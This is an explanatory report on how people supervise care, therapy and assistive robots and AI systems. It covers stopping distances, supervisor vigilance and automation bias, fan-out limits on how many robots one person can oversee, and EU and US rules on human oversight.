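The table applies the formula to a robot arm near a face, at two speeds, and to a mobile robot near an older person. The arm's slower speed is the feeding robot's limit of 12 centimetres a second. Its faster speed is 25 centimetres a second, which *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes as a general safety limit for collaborative robots while people are teaching them movements. The mobile robot travels at 0.4 metres a second. We assume that both robots decelerate at 1 metre per second squared and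 that the older person walks towards the mobile robot at 0.8 metres a second.

The delays are illustrative but based on the measurements above. An attentive supervisor in the room takes 1.5 seconds in total to intervene, and a remote connection adds half a second. A remote supervisor who is busy with something else takes ten seconds.

| What stops the robot | Delay | Arm at 12 cm/s | Arm at 25 cm/s | Mobile robot | Gap needed if the person keeps walking |
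|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor on the robot | 0.1 s | 2 cm | 6 cm | 12 cm | 0.5 m |
| Supervisor in the room, watching | 1.5 s | 19 cm | 41 cm | 68 cm | 2.2 m |
| Remote supervisor, watching | 2 s | 25 cm | 53 cm | 88 cm | 2.8 m |
| Remote supervisor, busy | 10 s | 1.2 m | 2.5 m | 4.1 m | 12.4 m |

Only the sensor is fast enough when the arm is near a face. In home trials of the bite-timing system *WAFFLE*, the researchers made the robot finish its movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth, because people in an earlier study had accidentally stopped it by opening their mouths in anticipation. If a supervisor in the room noticed a problem at that distance, even the slower arm would travel another 14 centimetres before stopping. The arm would have to approach at about 3 centimetres a second for the supervisor to have any chance of stopping it in time. This would add only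 about a second to each bite over the last 5 centimetres, but it would leave no margin for a slow reaction or a sudden movement of the head.

A mobile robot gives people more time to intervene, if there is enough space. *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured how close people would let a humanoid robot come. The robot walked towards 41 seated adults at 0.4 metres a second, and they pressed a button when they no longer felt comfortable. On average it stopped 0.62 to 0.98 metres away, depending on the position of its arms and the size of the room. To satisfy 80% of people, it would have needed to stop between 0.88 and 1.47 metres away.

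A supervisor in the room who reacts when the robot is 1.5 metres from an older person can stop it in time if the person stands still. If the person keeps walking, the two will collide before the robot stops. In a narrow hallway, the supervisor may not see the robot until it comes through a doorway less than 2 metres from the person. A robot moving at 1 metre a second would need 2 metres to stop, so it could hit the person even if they stood still.

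The participants in *CALM* were 18 to 44 years old, so older people may want more room. *CALM* measured distances from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. With its arms stretched out in front, the robot stopped 31 to 36 centimetres further away than with its arms down, but its hands reached 45 centimetres further forward, so they ended up closer to the person. A robot that measures distance only from its body would not detect this.

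If a remote supervisor is already watching, the connection delay lets the mobile robot travel only 20 centimetres further before it responds. A supervisor who is busy with something else adds more than 3 metres to that distance. A provider that wants remote staff to prevent collisions would need them to watch continuously, and even then a sensor on the robot would react much faster.

### The chess robot in Moscow

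On 19 July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at the Moscow Chess Open, even though adults were close by. According to The Washington Times (2022), the robot removed a piece and the boy quickly moved one of his own onto the same square. The robot reached for the new piece and caught his finger.

Accounts differ slightly on how adults freed a seven-year-old boy after a chess robot caught his finger in Moscow. The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022) reports that the arm pinched his finger for several seconds before a woman and three men ran in and freed him. Associated Press' *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes four adults struggling to free him. The Washington Times says two people can be seen trying to pull his finger from the robot's grip, and that this took about 15 seconds.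 None of these reports mentions anyone using a stop button.

The organisers partly blamed the boy. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy had hurried instead of giving the robot time to answer. But Lazarev said the operators of the rented robot had apparently overlooked some safety flaws, and that its suppliers would have to think again. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, called the robot "absolutely safe" and said the child had apparently violated safety rules. According to The Moscow Times (2022), Smagin said this was the first incident in the robot's 15 years of playing people. The boy finished the tournament with his finger in a cast, and his parents reportedly contacted the prosecutor's office.

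A chess robot is not safe for seven-year-olds to play against if its safety depends on them waiting their turn. If the fracture happened as the gripper closed, the adults could hardly have prevented it, although a quick release would have freed the boy sooner. A sensor that detected his hand over the board could have kept the arm away. A weaker grip would also have helped, since a chess piece is light.

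An ordinary emergency stop might have left the finger trapped. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely operated robot with two kinds of stop. One holds the arms still but lets staff move them by hand after pressing a button on the arm. The other cuts the power, and brakes then lock every joint. To free a trapped finger, rescuers need to be able to open the gripper, preferably without power. Stopping a robot during feeding or lifting can be unsafe in other ways.

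### What the machine has to do by itself

The machine itself has to prevent any harm that can happen within about two seconds. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains the two main ways engineers do this, based on ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots.

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must not touch people. It tracks their distance and slows or stops before the gap becomes smaller than its stopping distance. The gap must also allow for the person's movement. In *Safe physical HRI*, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.85 metres while the arm reacts and stops. The robot needs further space for its own movement and for measurement errors. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recalculates the required gap every 0.1 seconds, so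 the stop zone shrinks when the robot slows down. The safety monitoring made production take 11% longer than it would have without safety stops.

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts the robot's speed to keep the force and pressure of any collision below set levels. Feeding and dressing need this method because the robot must come close to the person or touch them. *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) tested a robot that placed food in the mouths of 11 able-bodied adults and stopped moving if the force exceeded 3 newtons. A researcher had to confirm each major stage before the robot moved towards the person. This division of work is sensible because the human decides whether to begin while there is time to think, and the robot responds automatically to force inside the mouth.

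Contact sensors also take time to react. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a touch-sensitive robot covering took up to 0.29 seconds. It tended to react more slowly to lighter contacts, and when it took more than 0.2 seconds, the estimated force averaged 60 newtons. That was well below the study's limit of 280 newtons, but it would be far too much for a fork in someone's mouth.

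Limits designed for factory workers may not protect a child or an older person. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobile robot into crash-test dummies. At 3.1 metres a second, a 60-kilogram robot hitting the child dummy's chest carried a 32% risk of serious injury, which rose to about 50% when the robot carried a passenger. At 1.0 and 1.5 metres a second, they found no significant risk of serious head or chest injury from the impact itself.

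Even at the slower speed of 1 metre a second, the adult dummy's estimated risk of a broken shin was 7.7%. The paper puts the risk of fracture for people over 70 at 1.68 times the usual level for men and 1.89 times for women. Its computer model also predicts that a blow to the head could give a small child concussion at only 0.15 metres a second. This doesn't necessarily contradict the crash tests, because a concussion can be less severe than the injuries they measured.

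When a robot knocks someone over, the fall may do more harm than the collision. In 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, and in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell, hitting the ground would have caused a serious head injury. This risk did not depend much on the robot's speed. A force limit does not prevent such falls, so a robot near an unsteady person should avoid all contact unless it is there to support them.

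### What sensors miss

A force sensor measures how hard something pushes, but not the reason for the push. In *Bimanual Telemanipulation with Force and Haptic Feedback through an Anthropomorphic Avatar System* (2023), a vigorous high five between a remotely operated robot and a person exceeded the force limits and stopped the robot's arm. Stopping a high five does little harm, but force limits can also fail to prevent more serious harm. A robot can stay within every limit while it feeds someone food they are allergic to or undresses a person who has said no.

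People can also become afraid before a robot touches them. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, one disabled participant said she felt threatened when the robot's thick arm approached her. The paper also suggests that future robots may need an alarm to call a carer if food enters someone's airway, which can happen even when the robot feeds them gently.

A supervisor who relies on when people press a stop button can miss their discomfort. Gao and colleagues ran their test in a narrow room and a wider one. In the narrow room, participants rated the robot's approach as less comfortable and their pupils were larger, which can be a sign of arousal or mental effort. But they did not stop the robot at a detectably different distance.

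Software may eventually read some of these signs, but it is slow so far. The system in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* took about six seconds to detect an error from people's faces. Some people made similar faces when the robot did something right as when it made an error. Six seconds is too long to prevent a collision, but it could be short enough to alert a therapist that a child has become upset.

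A human supervisor can use more of the available clues. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) found that people visibly reacted to about 98% of a robot's errors outside the laboratory, and for 58% of the errors they said something that gave more information about what was wrong. These clues don't require force measurements. But when the robot made several errors in a row, people disengaged in 46% of interactions, for instance by looking at their phones or walking away. A child who can't walk away may go quiet instead, so the supervisor needs to know the child well enough to tell whether they are content or have given up.

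## What supervision demands of the supervisor

Telling whether a quiet child is content or has given up takes close attention, and a therapist who also has to run a robot may have little to spare. With the first version of Kaspar, a small humanoid robot for autistic children, an adult had to trigger every action. Wood, Zaraki and colleagues (2019) explain in *Developing Kaspar* that operators had to divide their attention between the child and the robot to keep its responses suitable. They judge the mental workload too high for long-term use.

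In one early study, the robot Kaspar played a collaborative game autonomously, but the game was too rigid for children with greater support needs, who need an adult to adjust it as they play. In the newer version, the software proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval, much as DREAM's robot does. A red box on the screen shows the action the software has chosen from its sensor readings, and a green box shows the action that fits the current stage of the game. If the two differ, the operator can pick the green one.

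Wood and colleagues tried this with four autistic children at a school. The children could play the games, but difficult lighting sometimes caused object recognition errors that a researcher had to override. The developers give no figures for the operator's workload, so it is unclear how much attention the new system freed for the child.

A group is harder to watch than one child. *What helps, what hinders?* (Wasic, Erzgräber et al., 2024) describes a mobile robot that took part in therapy for six to eight people with dementia. Engineers first controlled it from outside the room. When the therapists took over with a tablet, they had to concentrate so hard on the controls that they could not pay enough attention to the group. A panel that included therapists, engineers and a resident with dementia asked for simpler, partly automatic controls.

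The same robot could also save the therapists work. While it read out the news or led karaoke, they could watch the participants, help someone to the toilet or rest for a moment during the two-hour session. The burden on therapists depends partly on how often the robot needs a command, and one command is enough for it to read a news article for several minutes. A therapist who is helping someone in the toilet can't watch the robot, but this matters little during karaoke.

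### Eighty minutes with little to do

At the other extreme, a robot can do nearly all the talking. Platz, Pedersen and Bobe (2023), in *Feasibility, coverage, and inter-rater reliability of the assessment of therapeutic interaction*, filmed 17 stroke survivors as a humanoid robot led them through arm exercises. They analysed two sessions per patient. A member of staff sat in the background and could step in. Patients with more severe weakness also had a helper to support the arm, which the robot could not do.

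| Who gave instructions | Average number per session | Average time per session |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 287 | About 25 minutes |
| Supervisor | 8 | About 35 seconds |
| Helper, in the 18 sessions that had one | 30 | About 57 seconds |

Sessions lasted 81 minutes on average. The supervisor spoke for only about a minute, or roughly 1% of the session, including friendly remarks.

Two trained raters watched the videos and scored how attentive the supervisor was. Both gave average scores of at least 9 out of 10, but their scores for individual sessions were almost unrelated. This may be partly because nearly all the scores were high, which left few differences to agree on. It may also be because a person sitting quietly in the background looks much the same whether or not they are following the exercises. The raters agreed well about the helpers and the patients, who had something visible to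 do. Clinics will therefore need more than video to tell whether their supervisors are paying attention.

### Why measures of workload disagree

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people how demanding they found a task. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In the full version, people also compare these six factors in pairs and choose which contributed more to their workload. The factors they choose more often count for more in the final score.

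A second way to measure how much attention a robot takes is to give its supervisor an extra task. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* suggests tasks such as mental arithmetic or reading email. If people get more of the extra task done while the robot performs just as well, the robot must be taking up less of their attention. This works in a laboratory, but it would be irresponsible to distract the only person watching a frightened child.

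Software can also easily count the supervisor's inputs. But Olsen and Goodrich point out that most of the effort is usually mental, and someone can watch a robot intently for minutes without pressing anything. Inputs can also become easier while their number stays the same. The teacher in Plymouth said her workload had fallen, although she made about as many decisions as before.

Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, used several measures at once. Thirteen people, with an average age of 26, watched a robot arm through cameras as it sorted three objects into coloured boxes. Under manual control, they did all the steering. Under shared control, they moved the arm close to each object and the robot did the precise gripping and placing. Under supervisory control, the robot did the whole task while they confirmed or corrected its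 actions. The robot made no mistakes in the first experiment.

| Average result | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| NASA-TLX workload score | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Mental workload, estimated from the eyes | 77% | 50% | 33% |
| Time spent looking at the relevant parts of the screen | 71% | 63% | 48% |

Supervisory control was by far the least work, and 12 of the 13 people liked it best. People also looked at the task least in this condition. A low workload score can therefore mean that a system is well designed, that its supervisor has stopped watching, or both.

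In the second experiment, the robot made one to three mistakes in six actions. It either chose the wrong object or box, or gripped or placed an object badly. People had to catch each mistake before they confirmed the action. The task generally took longer and needed more physical effort with three mistakes than with one, but estimated mental workload did not change significantly.

One explanation is that people have to check every action, whether one is wrong or three are. Another is that the mental measure, based on pupil size and eye movements, was too crude to show a difference among 13 people. The physical and mental measures could also both be right, because correcting a mistake takes arm movements, while people have to pay attention even when there is no mistake to correct.

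Questionnaire scores don't transfer easily between tasks. The weighting Lin and colleagues used gave time pressure no weight. That may suit sorting objects without a deadline, but a therapist with two seconds to veto a robot's action could find time pressure the worst part of the job.

If the robot made occasional mistakes, 12 of the 13 participants still preferred supervisory control. If mistakes were frequent, five preferred it and five preferred to steer by hand. One participant liked more autonomy because "I can focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable". That attitude is reasonable when the task involves coloured boxes, but worrying when the robot is dressing someone. Some participants felt more engaged under shared control and better able to detect errors. Five of 78 trials failed under shared control and seven of 78 under supervisory control, a difference too small to show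 whether they were right.

### Losing attention and trusting the machine

The sorting task took a minute or two, and mistakes were common. Supervisors in care may watch for hours while nothing goes wrong, as AMIE's physicians did. People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after wartime radar operators had been missing submarines. For two hours, men watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each half-hour after that, so most of the decline came within the first hour.

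Rare events are also harder to spot from the start. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

In 1,000 pictures, the volunteers would miss about 35 tools when tools were common and three when they were rare. If robot errors follow the same pattern, a robot that rarely makes mistakes is still safer overall, but its supervisor catches a smaller share of its mistakes. A manufacturer should not assume that supervisors will catch errors in the finished product as reliably as they did in early trials, when there were many more.

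Supervisors also get less practice at intervening as systems improve. Suppose one chatbot conversation in 500 needs a safety stop and a clinician watches ten conversations a day. The clinician will have to stop one about every ten working weeks. If the chatbot becomes ten times safer, a stop will be needed about once every two years. By then the clinician may have forgotten where the stop button is and what to say to the patient.

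Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even an alert supervisor. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it with a simulated flying task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some students had a computer aid that pointed out problems on the instruments, while others had only the instruments. When the aid missed a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

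A therapist could make both kinds of mistake. If the screen normally warns when a child loses interest, the therapist may stop looking for signs of boredom and miss them when no warning comes. If the screen labels a child "happy", the therapist may believe the label even though the child is leaning away.

Supervisors are more likely to miss failures when they have other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while software monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. This is a reason to take other duties away from the person watching a robot, but a therapist who supervises one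 also has to attend to the child.

### Rotation, tests and other remedies

Rotating supervisors is the remedy for declining vigilance with the longest record. Mackworth found that men who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour breaks avoided the decline. Some evidence suggests that rotation is practical with children. In *Encouraging classroom activities for children using avatar robots*, several people took turns operating a classroom robot remotely. Before each change, they shared what the robot and the children had talked about. The children reported no discomfort and may not have noticed the changes. But the trial studied how the children felt about the robot, so it does not show that fresh operators noticed more.

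Rotating supervisors also has a drawback in care that it does not have when the task is watching a blank dial. A new supervisor may not know that a particular child hums when upset, so a tired parent might notice the distress sooner than a rested stranger. The parent of a child with diabetes, however, may have nobody to take over.

To test screeners, airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screeners whether they caught them. This makes targets less rare and shows managers who is missing them. A robot's software could test its supervisor in a similar way by proposing an obviously unsuitable action that it would never carry out, even if the supervisor failed to reject it. A clinic can't safely plant a dangerous sentence in a live chat, because the patient would see it too, but it could mix recorded conversations into the supervisor's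 work. Tests like these only cover dangers that somebody has thought of.

Another remedy is to give supervisors something to do. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996) that people became better at spotting the software's failures after they had briefly done its job by hand. A therapist could similarly choose all of a robot's actions for five minutes in each session, which would also keep them in practice. In the stroke sessions, the supervisor could record every ten minutes how tired the patient looked. The extra task has to direct attention to the recipient. Valiton and colleagues' volunteers did sums while they supervised a nursing robot, which is unlikely to have helped them notice its errors.

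Explanations can make automation bias worse, even though they seem an obvious remedy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People may simply trust a fluent explanation too. Kaspar's red and green boxes may be more useful because they show a disagreement that the operator has to settle, without giving reasons for one answer. Wood and colleagues did not test whether the boxes helped operators catch more errors.

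The evidence that there are ways to keep supervisors alert comes mainly from laboratory tasks much simpler than watching a child. Rotating supervisors and giving them short spells of manual control look like the best candidates for a trial in care, since both are cheap and neither requires a staged emergency.

### How many systems one person can supervise

If one robot keeps its supervisor busy for only a minute in every session, a care provider will want that person to watch several. Fan-out is the number of systems one supervisor can handle at once without loss of performance. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a way to estimate it, which others usually write as:

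Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose a home robot runs for 30 minutes on average before it needs help, and helping it takes three minutes. The fan-out, or the number of robots one supervisor can handle, is 30 / 3 + 1 = 11. After helping one robot, the supervisor has 30 minutes to help the other ten before the first needs help again.

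In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of this idea with simulated robots that searched a maze. Groups of eight people competed for cash prizes, and each person had 18 robots. On average, people kept 1.5 robots active if the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 if they could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 if they could plan a route around them. In an easier maze, the last figure rose to 9.1. The results fitted the formula fairly well, except when people could barely keep one robot going.

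Olsen and Wood list four parts of interaction time: checking which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. The first two probably take longer as robots are added, so the three minutes in the example might become four or five. The simulated robots also never crashed, which made them easier to leave alone than real ones.

More basically, the formula assumes perfect timing. With 11 robots, the supervisor has no free time, and each robot must need help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Real robots need help at random times. The table below keeps the averages of 30 and three minutes but assumes that individual times vary randomly and that the supervisor handles requests in the order they arrive.

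| Robots | Supervisor busy | Requests that arrive while the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% of the time | 18% | 0.6 minutes |
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 1.4 minutes |
| 7 | 59% | 52% | 2.5 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 6.4 minutes |

With 11 robots, the average wait is more than twice as long as the repair. Even with seven, about half of the requests wait, although the supervisor seems to have plenty of spare time. A manager who looks only at how busy the staff are would miss this. The waits are averages, so some people would wait much longer. Requests may also come in clusters, for example if an internet fault stops several robots at once, and waits would then be longer than those in the table.

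Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits three minutes, the estimated fan-out drops from 11 to six. This wait includes time in the queue and the time before the supervisor realises that the robot needs help. In a military simulation in which each person supervised four drones, including the waits lowered the estimate by up to 67%, and failure to notice a problem contributed the most. Automation can shorten the queue, but the supervisor still has to notice problems. When the drones were highly automated and people mainly had to intervene in exceptional cases, including the waits lowered the estimate by 36%.

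The experiment was small, with twelve participants, nine of them pilots, divided into groups of three, according to MIT lecture slides. Its percentages should not be applied directly to a care home, but delays there seem likely to have the same cause, particularly if the robots don't report their own faults. Cummings and Mitchell also cite research in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

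Some researchers think the original fan-out formula underestimates how many robots one person can supervise. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* concludes that the largest workable team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate, and that robots survey an area much faster when their requests are handled in a well-chosen order than when they are handled first come, first served. A more recent dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), finds instead that the older estimates are too high, partly because neglect time combines the robot's abilities and its supervisor's behavior in a single measure.

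The harm a wait does depends on the robot's task. A surveying robot that stands still for five minutes only covers less ground, and a larger team of robots can make up for it. If an older woman's robot stops in front of her bathroom door, ten other robots working well don't help her. Care providers should therefore decide the longest acceptable wait first and use it to set the number of robots per supervisor. They also need to put the most urgent request first, even if doing several quick jobs would shorten the queue.

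### Talking to several people at once

Supervising several robots is harder when they hold conversations, because a supervisor can glance at four maps but can't follow four people talking at once. *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) identifies the need to listen to several conversations as a special challenge of social robots.

Their group had worked on the problem for several years. *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (2008) describes a system in which one operator handled up to four robots, controlling one while monitoring the rest. In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* (2009), Glas, Kanda and colleagues let one person control four robots that both talked and moved around. A person who has asked a question expects an answer at once, while a robot on its way somewhere can usually wait. Glas and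 colleagues therefore combined both kinds of demand in a single system of priorities and tested it in a shopping arcade.

Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011), in *How many social robots can one operator control?*, proposed customer satisfaction as an important measure of how well a team of one operator and several robots works. This measure makes sense in a shop, but in a care home it could miss delays, because a resident who has waited politely for ten minutes may still say that everything was fine.

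A later trial in Japan shows how often two conversations can need the same operator at once. *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations* (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024) describes two booths at an aquarium in Osaka, with two small robots in each. The robots asked visitors about their favourite animals. The one operator responsible for both booths then took over a robot's voice to recommend a souvenir.

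Joining a conversation halfway through is awkward, so the robots gave the operator time. Before the handover, they talked to each other and mentioned what the visitor liked. During the recommendation, the operator could press a button to make the second robot ask a useful question, such as one about the price. Care staff who take over from a chatbot could use the same kind of short spoken summary.

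The operator handled 286 of the 366 conversations completed on the days set aside for this arrangement. When both booths were occupied, the operator finished the first recommendation 194 times and started the second in 148 of those cases (76%). In the other 46, the second recommendation did not start because of technical problems, such as an unstable connection, or because the operator could not start it quickly enough.

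A conversation lasted about 359 seconds and needed the operator for about 81 of them, so the fan-out formula predicts that one operator could handle roughly four conversations at once. The operator had only two booths but missed almost a quarter of the second recommendations. Some of these failures were technical, so they don't all reflect the limits of a human operator.

If the operator was late, the robots recommended a souvenir themselves. Visitors were more willing to recommend the robots to a friend when the operator had taken part, but they did not rate their satisfaction significantly higher, so an operator who missed a conversation did little harm. Sakai and colleagues did not measure fatigue. They suggest that the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to predict waiting times, could show how many booths one person can serve. Carrying on alone is a much worse fallback for a robot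 that has just heard someone mention chest pain, so it would need a second person to call if the operator was late.

Remote operation can also be a job for people who need care themselves. *The experience of a tele-operated avatar being touched* mentions a system that lets disabled café workers control several robots at once. In the paper's own experiment, operators felt more discomfort when someone touched their avatar, a strain that counting robots per person would not measure.

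### Choosing who deals with a failure

A provider with more than one supervisor has to decide whom a robot should call. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) tested software that makes this choice. Twenty people worked in pairs while a nursing robot collected medicines from shelves. One person in the room wore augmented-reality glasses, and the other worked remotely at a screen. Both solved Sudoku puzzles until the robot needed help, for instance because a box of medicine was hidden behind another or too big to grip.

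The software works in four steps:

1. It rates each failure for physical effort, mental effort and urgency.
2. It estimates how well each person can meet those demands, based on how they handled earlier failures.
3. It calculates a score for each person: capability × (reward for speed − share of the repair work so far).
4. It gives the failure to the person with the higher score, then updates its estimates according to the result.

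The pairs fixed 85% of failures in time with the software, compared with 69% when the choice was random. The robot spent an average of 258 seconds per trial waiting for someone to fix a failure, down from 313. The two people also shared the work more evenly, and they solved Sudoku puzzles at the same rate as before.

Success rates differed greatly between the two jobs, which the average does not show. People in the room fixed almost every failure in time under both methods. Remote operators fixed 40.5% in time with random allocation and only 55% even with the software. Sending every failure to the person in the room would have raised the success rate, but on a ward that person would be a nurse, and the failures would keep interrupting their other work.

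Spreading the work can conflict with speed. Suppose a nurse in the room takes 30 seconds per repair and has done 60% of the repair work, while a remote operator takes 65 seconds and has done 40%. For a failure of the highest urgency, the formula gives the nurse a speed reward of 0.85 and the remote operator 0.675. Subtracting each person's share of the work leaves the nurse with a score of 0.25 and the remote operator with 0.275, so the software calls the remote operator if it considers them equally capable. But in the researchers' simulation, such an urgent failure had to be fixed within 50 seconds, so the remote operator would probably be too late.

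Genua and colleagues acknowledge that, to balance the workload, the software sometimes assigns people failures beyond their estimated abilities. They accept this because it may delay a repair but does not prevent it. A delay is fine for a box of medicine on a shelf. If the robot is holding a patient's arm, the software should first rule out anyone unlikely to respond in time, and only then balance the workload.

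The software also does not model fatigue. A nurse who was quick at the start of a night shift may be slow by five in the morning, and the software would detect this only through late repairs. The participants, who were 25 on average, knew the robot would keep failing, so they had little chance to become bored. Someone who has waited three hours for a call may take longer to respond than one would expect from their record.

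## Who must be able to intervene, and who answers for a failure

If a robot calls a tired nurse at five in the morning and she responds too late, the nurse, the hospital that gave her too many robots to supervise, or the company that made them may have to answer for the result. New European laws give makers and hospitals duties in this situation, but most of those duties do not yet apply as of early December 2026.

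### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the main European rule on human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and AI that recognises emotions. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, the people who do this must be able to:

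- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override what it has decided
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state

The list covers much of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues think a supervisor needs. It is weaker on attention, because a therapist can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong label at the end of a long day. The Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also says that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and should help the supervisor decide whether, when and how to intervene.

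Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that even after those dates, a company can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. A clinic could therefore buy a new therapy robot in 2030 that has never had to meet Article 14.

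Many chatbots will fall outside the article. Unlike most software that diagnoses patients, a general chatbot that a teenager confides in would not usually count as a medical device.

The EU's new machinery law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about robots that move around. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and an alert when something dangerous happens or is about to happen. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is off.

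MoveCare's web page would have met only part of this, because it did not alert anyone to problems. In the two homes with poor internet connections, a robot built to these rules might have had to stand still, which prevents collisions but leaves an older person without reminders. The rules also limit what a supervisor can do. A daughter who wants to drive the robot into the kitchen to look for her father would need a separate remote-control mode, and the law would probably treat her as the robot's driver.

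The July changes also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. According to EUR-Lex, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery law exempts prototypes for temporary use in laboratories, but that exemption might not cover a trial in someone's flat.

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014 and is under revision. According to ISO's *Robotics*, the catalogue entry for the final draft, the new edition will cover service robots in personal and commercial use. ISO registered the draft for formal approval in July 2025 and had not yet approved it in June 2026. The draft excludes medical applications, so whether it covers a robot that leads older people through exercises may depend on whether the maker sells the robot as treatment.

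American device rules sometimes specify the supervisor more precisely. FDA (2015) set special conditions for powered exoskeletons, which help people with paralysed legs to stand and walk. Clinical tests must consider how much supervision is necessary, and makers must provide training for the clinician, the user and a companion. According to Innolitics, people with spinal injuries between T7 and L5 can walk with the Indego exoskeleton if a specially trained companion is present, while people with higher injuries, between T4 and T6, can use it only in rehabilitation institutions. The clearance thus specifies who must be present and where, which Article 14 leaves to the maker and the clinic.

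Illinois has restricted AI therapy much more severely. Its 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is meant to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. A licensed therapist can use AI for paperwork, but cannot let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. Both bans apply even if the therapist supervises the AI live. A robot like DREAM's, which estimates a child's emotions, could be illegal in a therapist's office even if the therapist approved its every move. The law protects people from bad chatbots, but it also prevents them from getting therapy from closely supervised ones like Therabot.

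### A therapist, a child and a broken wrist

Suppose a European clinic uses a robot like DREAM's with a four-year-old after all these rules take effect. The software proposes a loud cheer. The proposal reaches the therapist's screen half a second late, while she is looking at the child. The two-second veto window closes and the robot cheers. The child, who is frightened of noise, falls off the chair and breaks a wrist.

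The maker had to design the robot so that a therapist could oversee it effectively. If the maker knew that proposals could arrive late and still chose a two-second window, the failure began with the design. The maker also had to help the clinic understand the software's limits. A therapist who doesn't know that the software often misreads facial expressions has little reason to question the word "happy" on her screen.

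Under the AI Act, the clinic is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the clinic told the therapist to run the robot, hold the child's toys and take notes at the same time, she probably lacked that support. If the injury from the fall counts as a serious incident, the clinic must immediately tell the maker and the authorities. It must also stop using the robot if it has reason to think that following the instructions could be dangerous.

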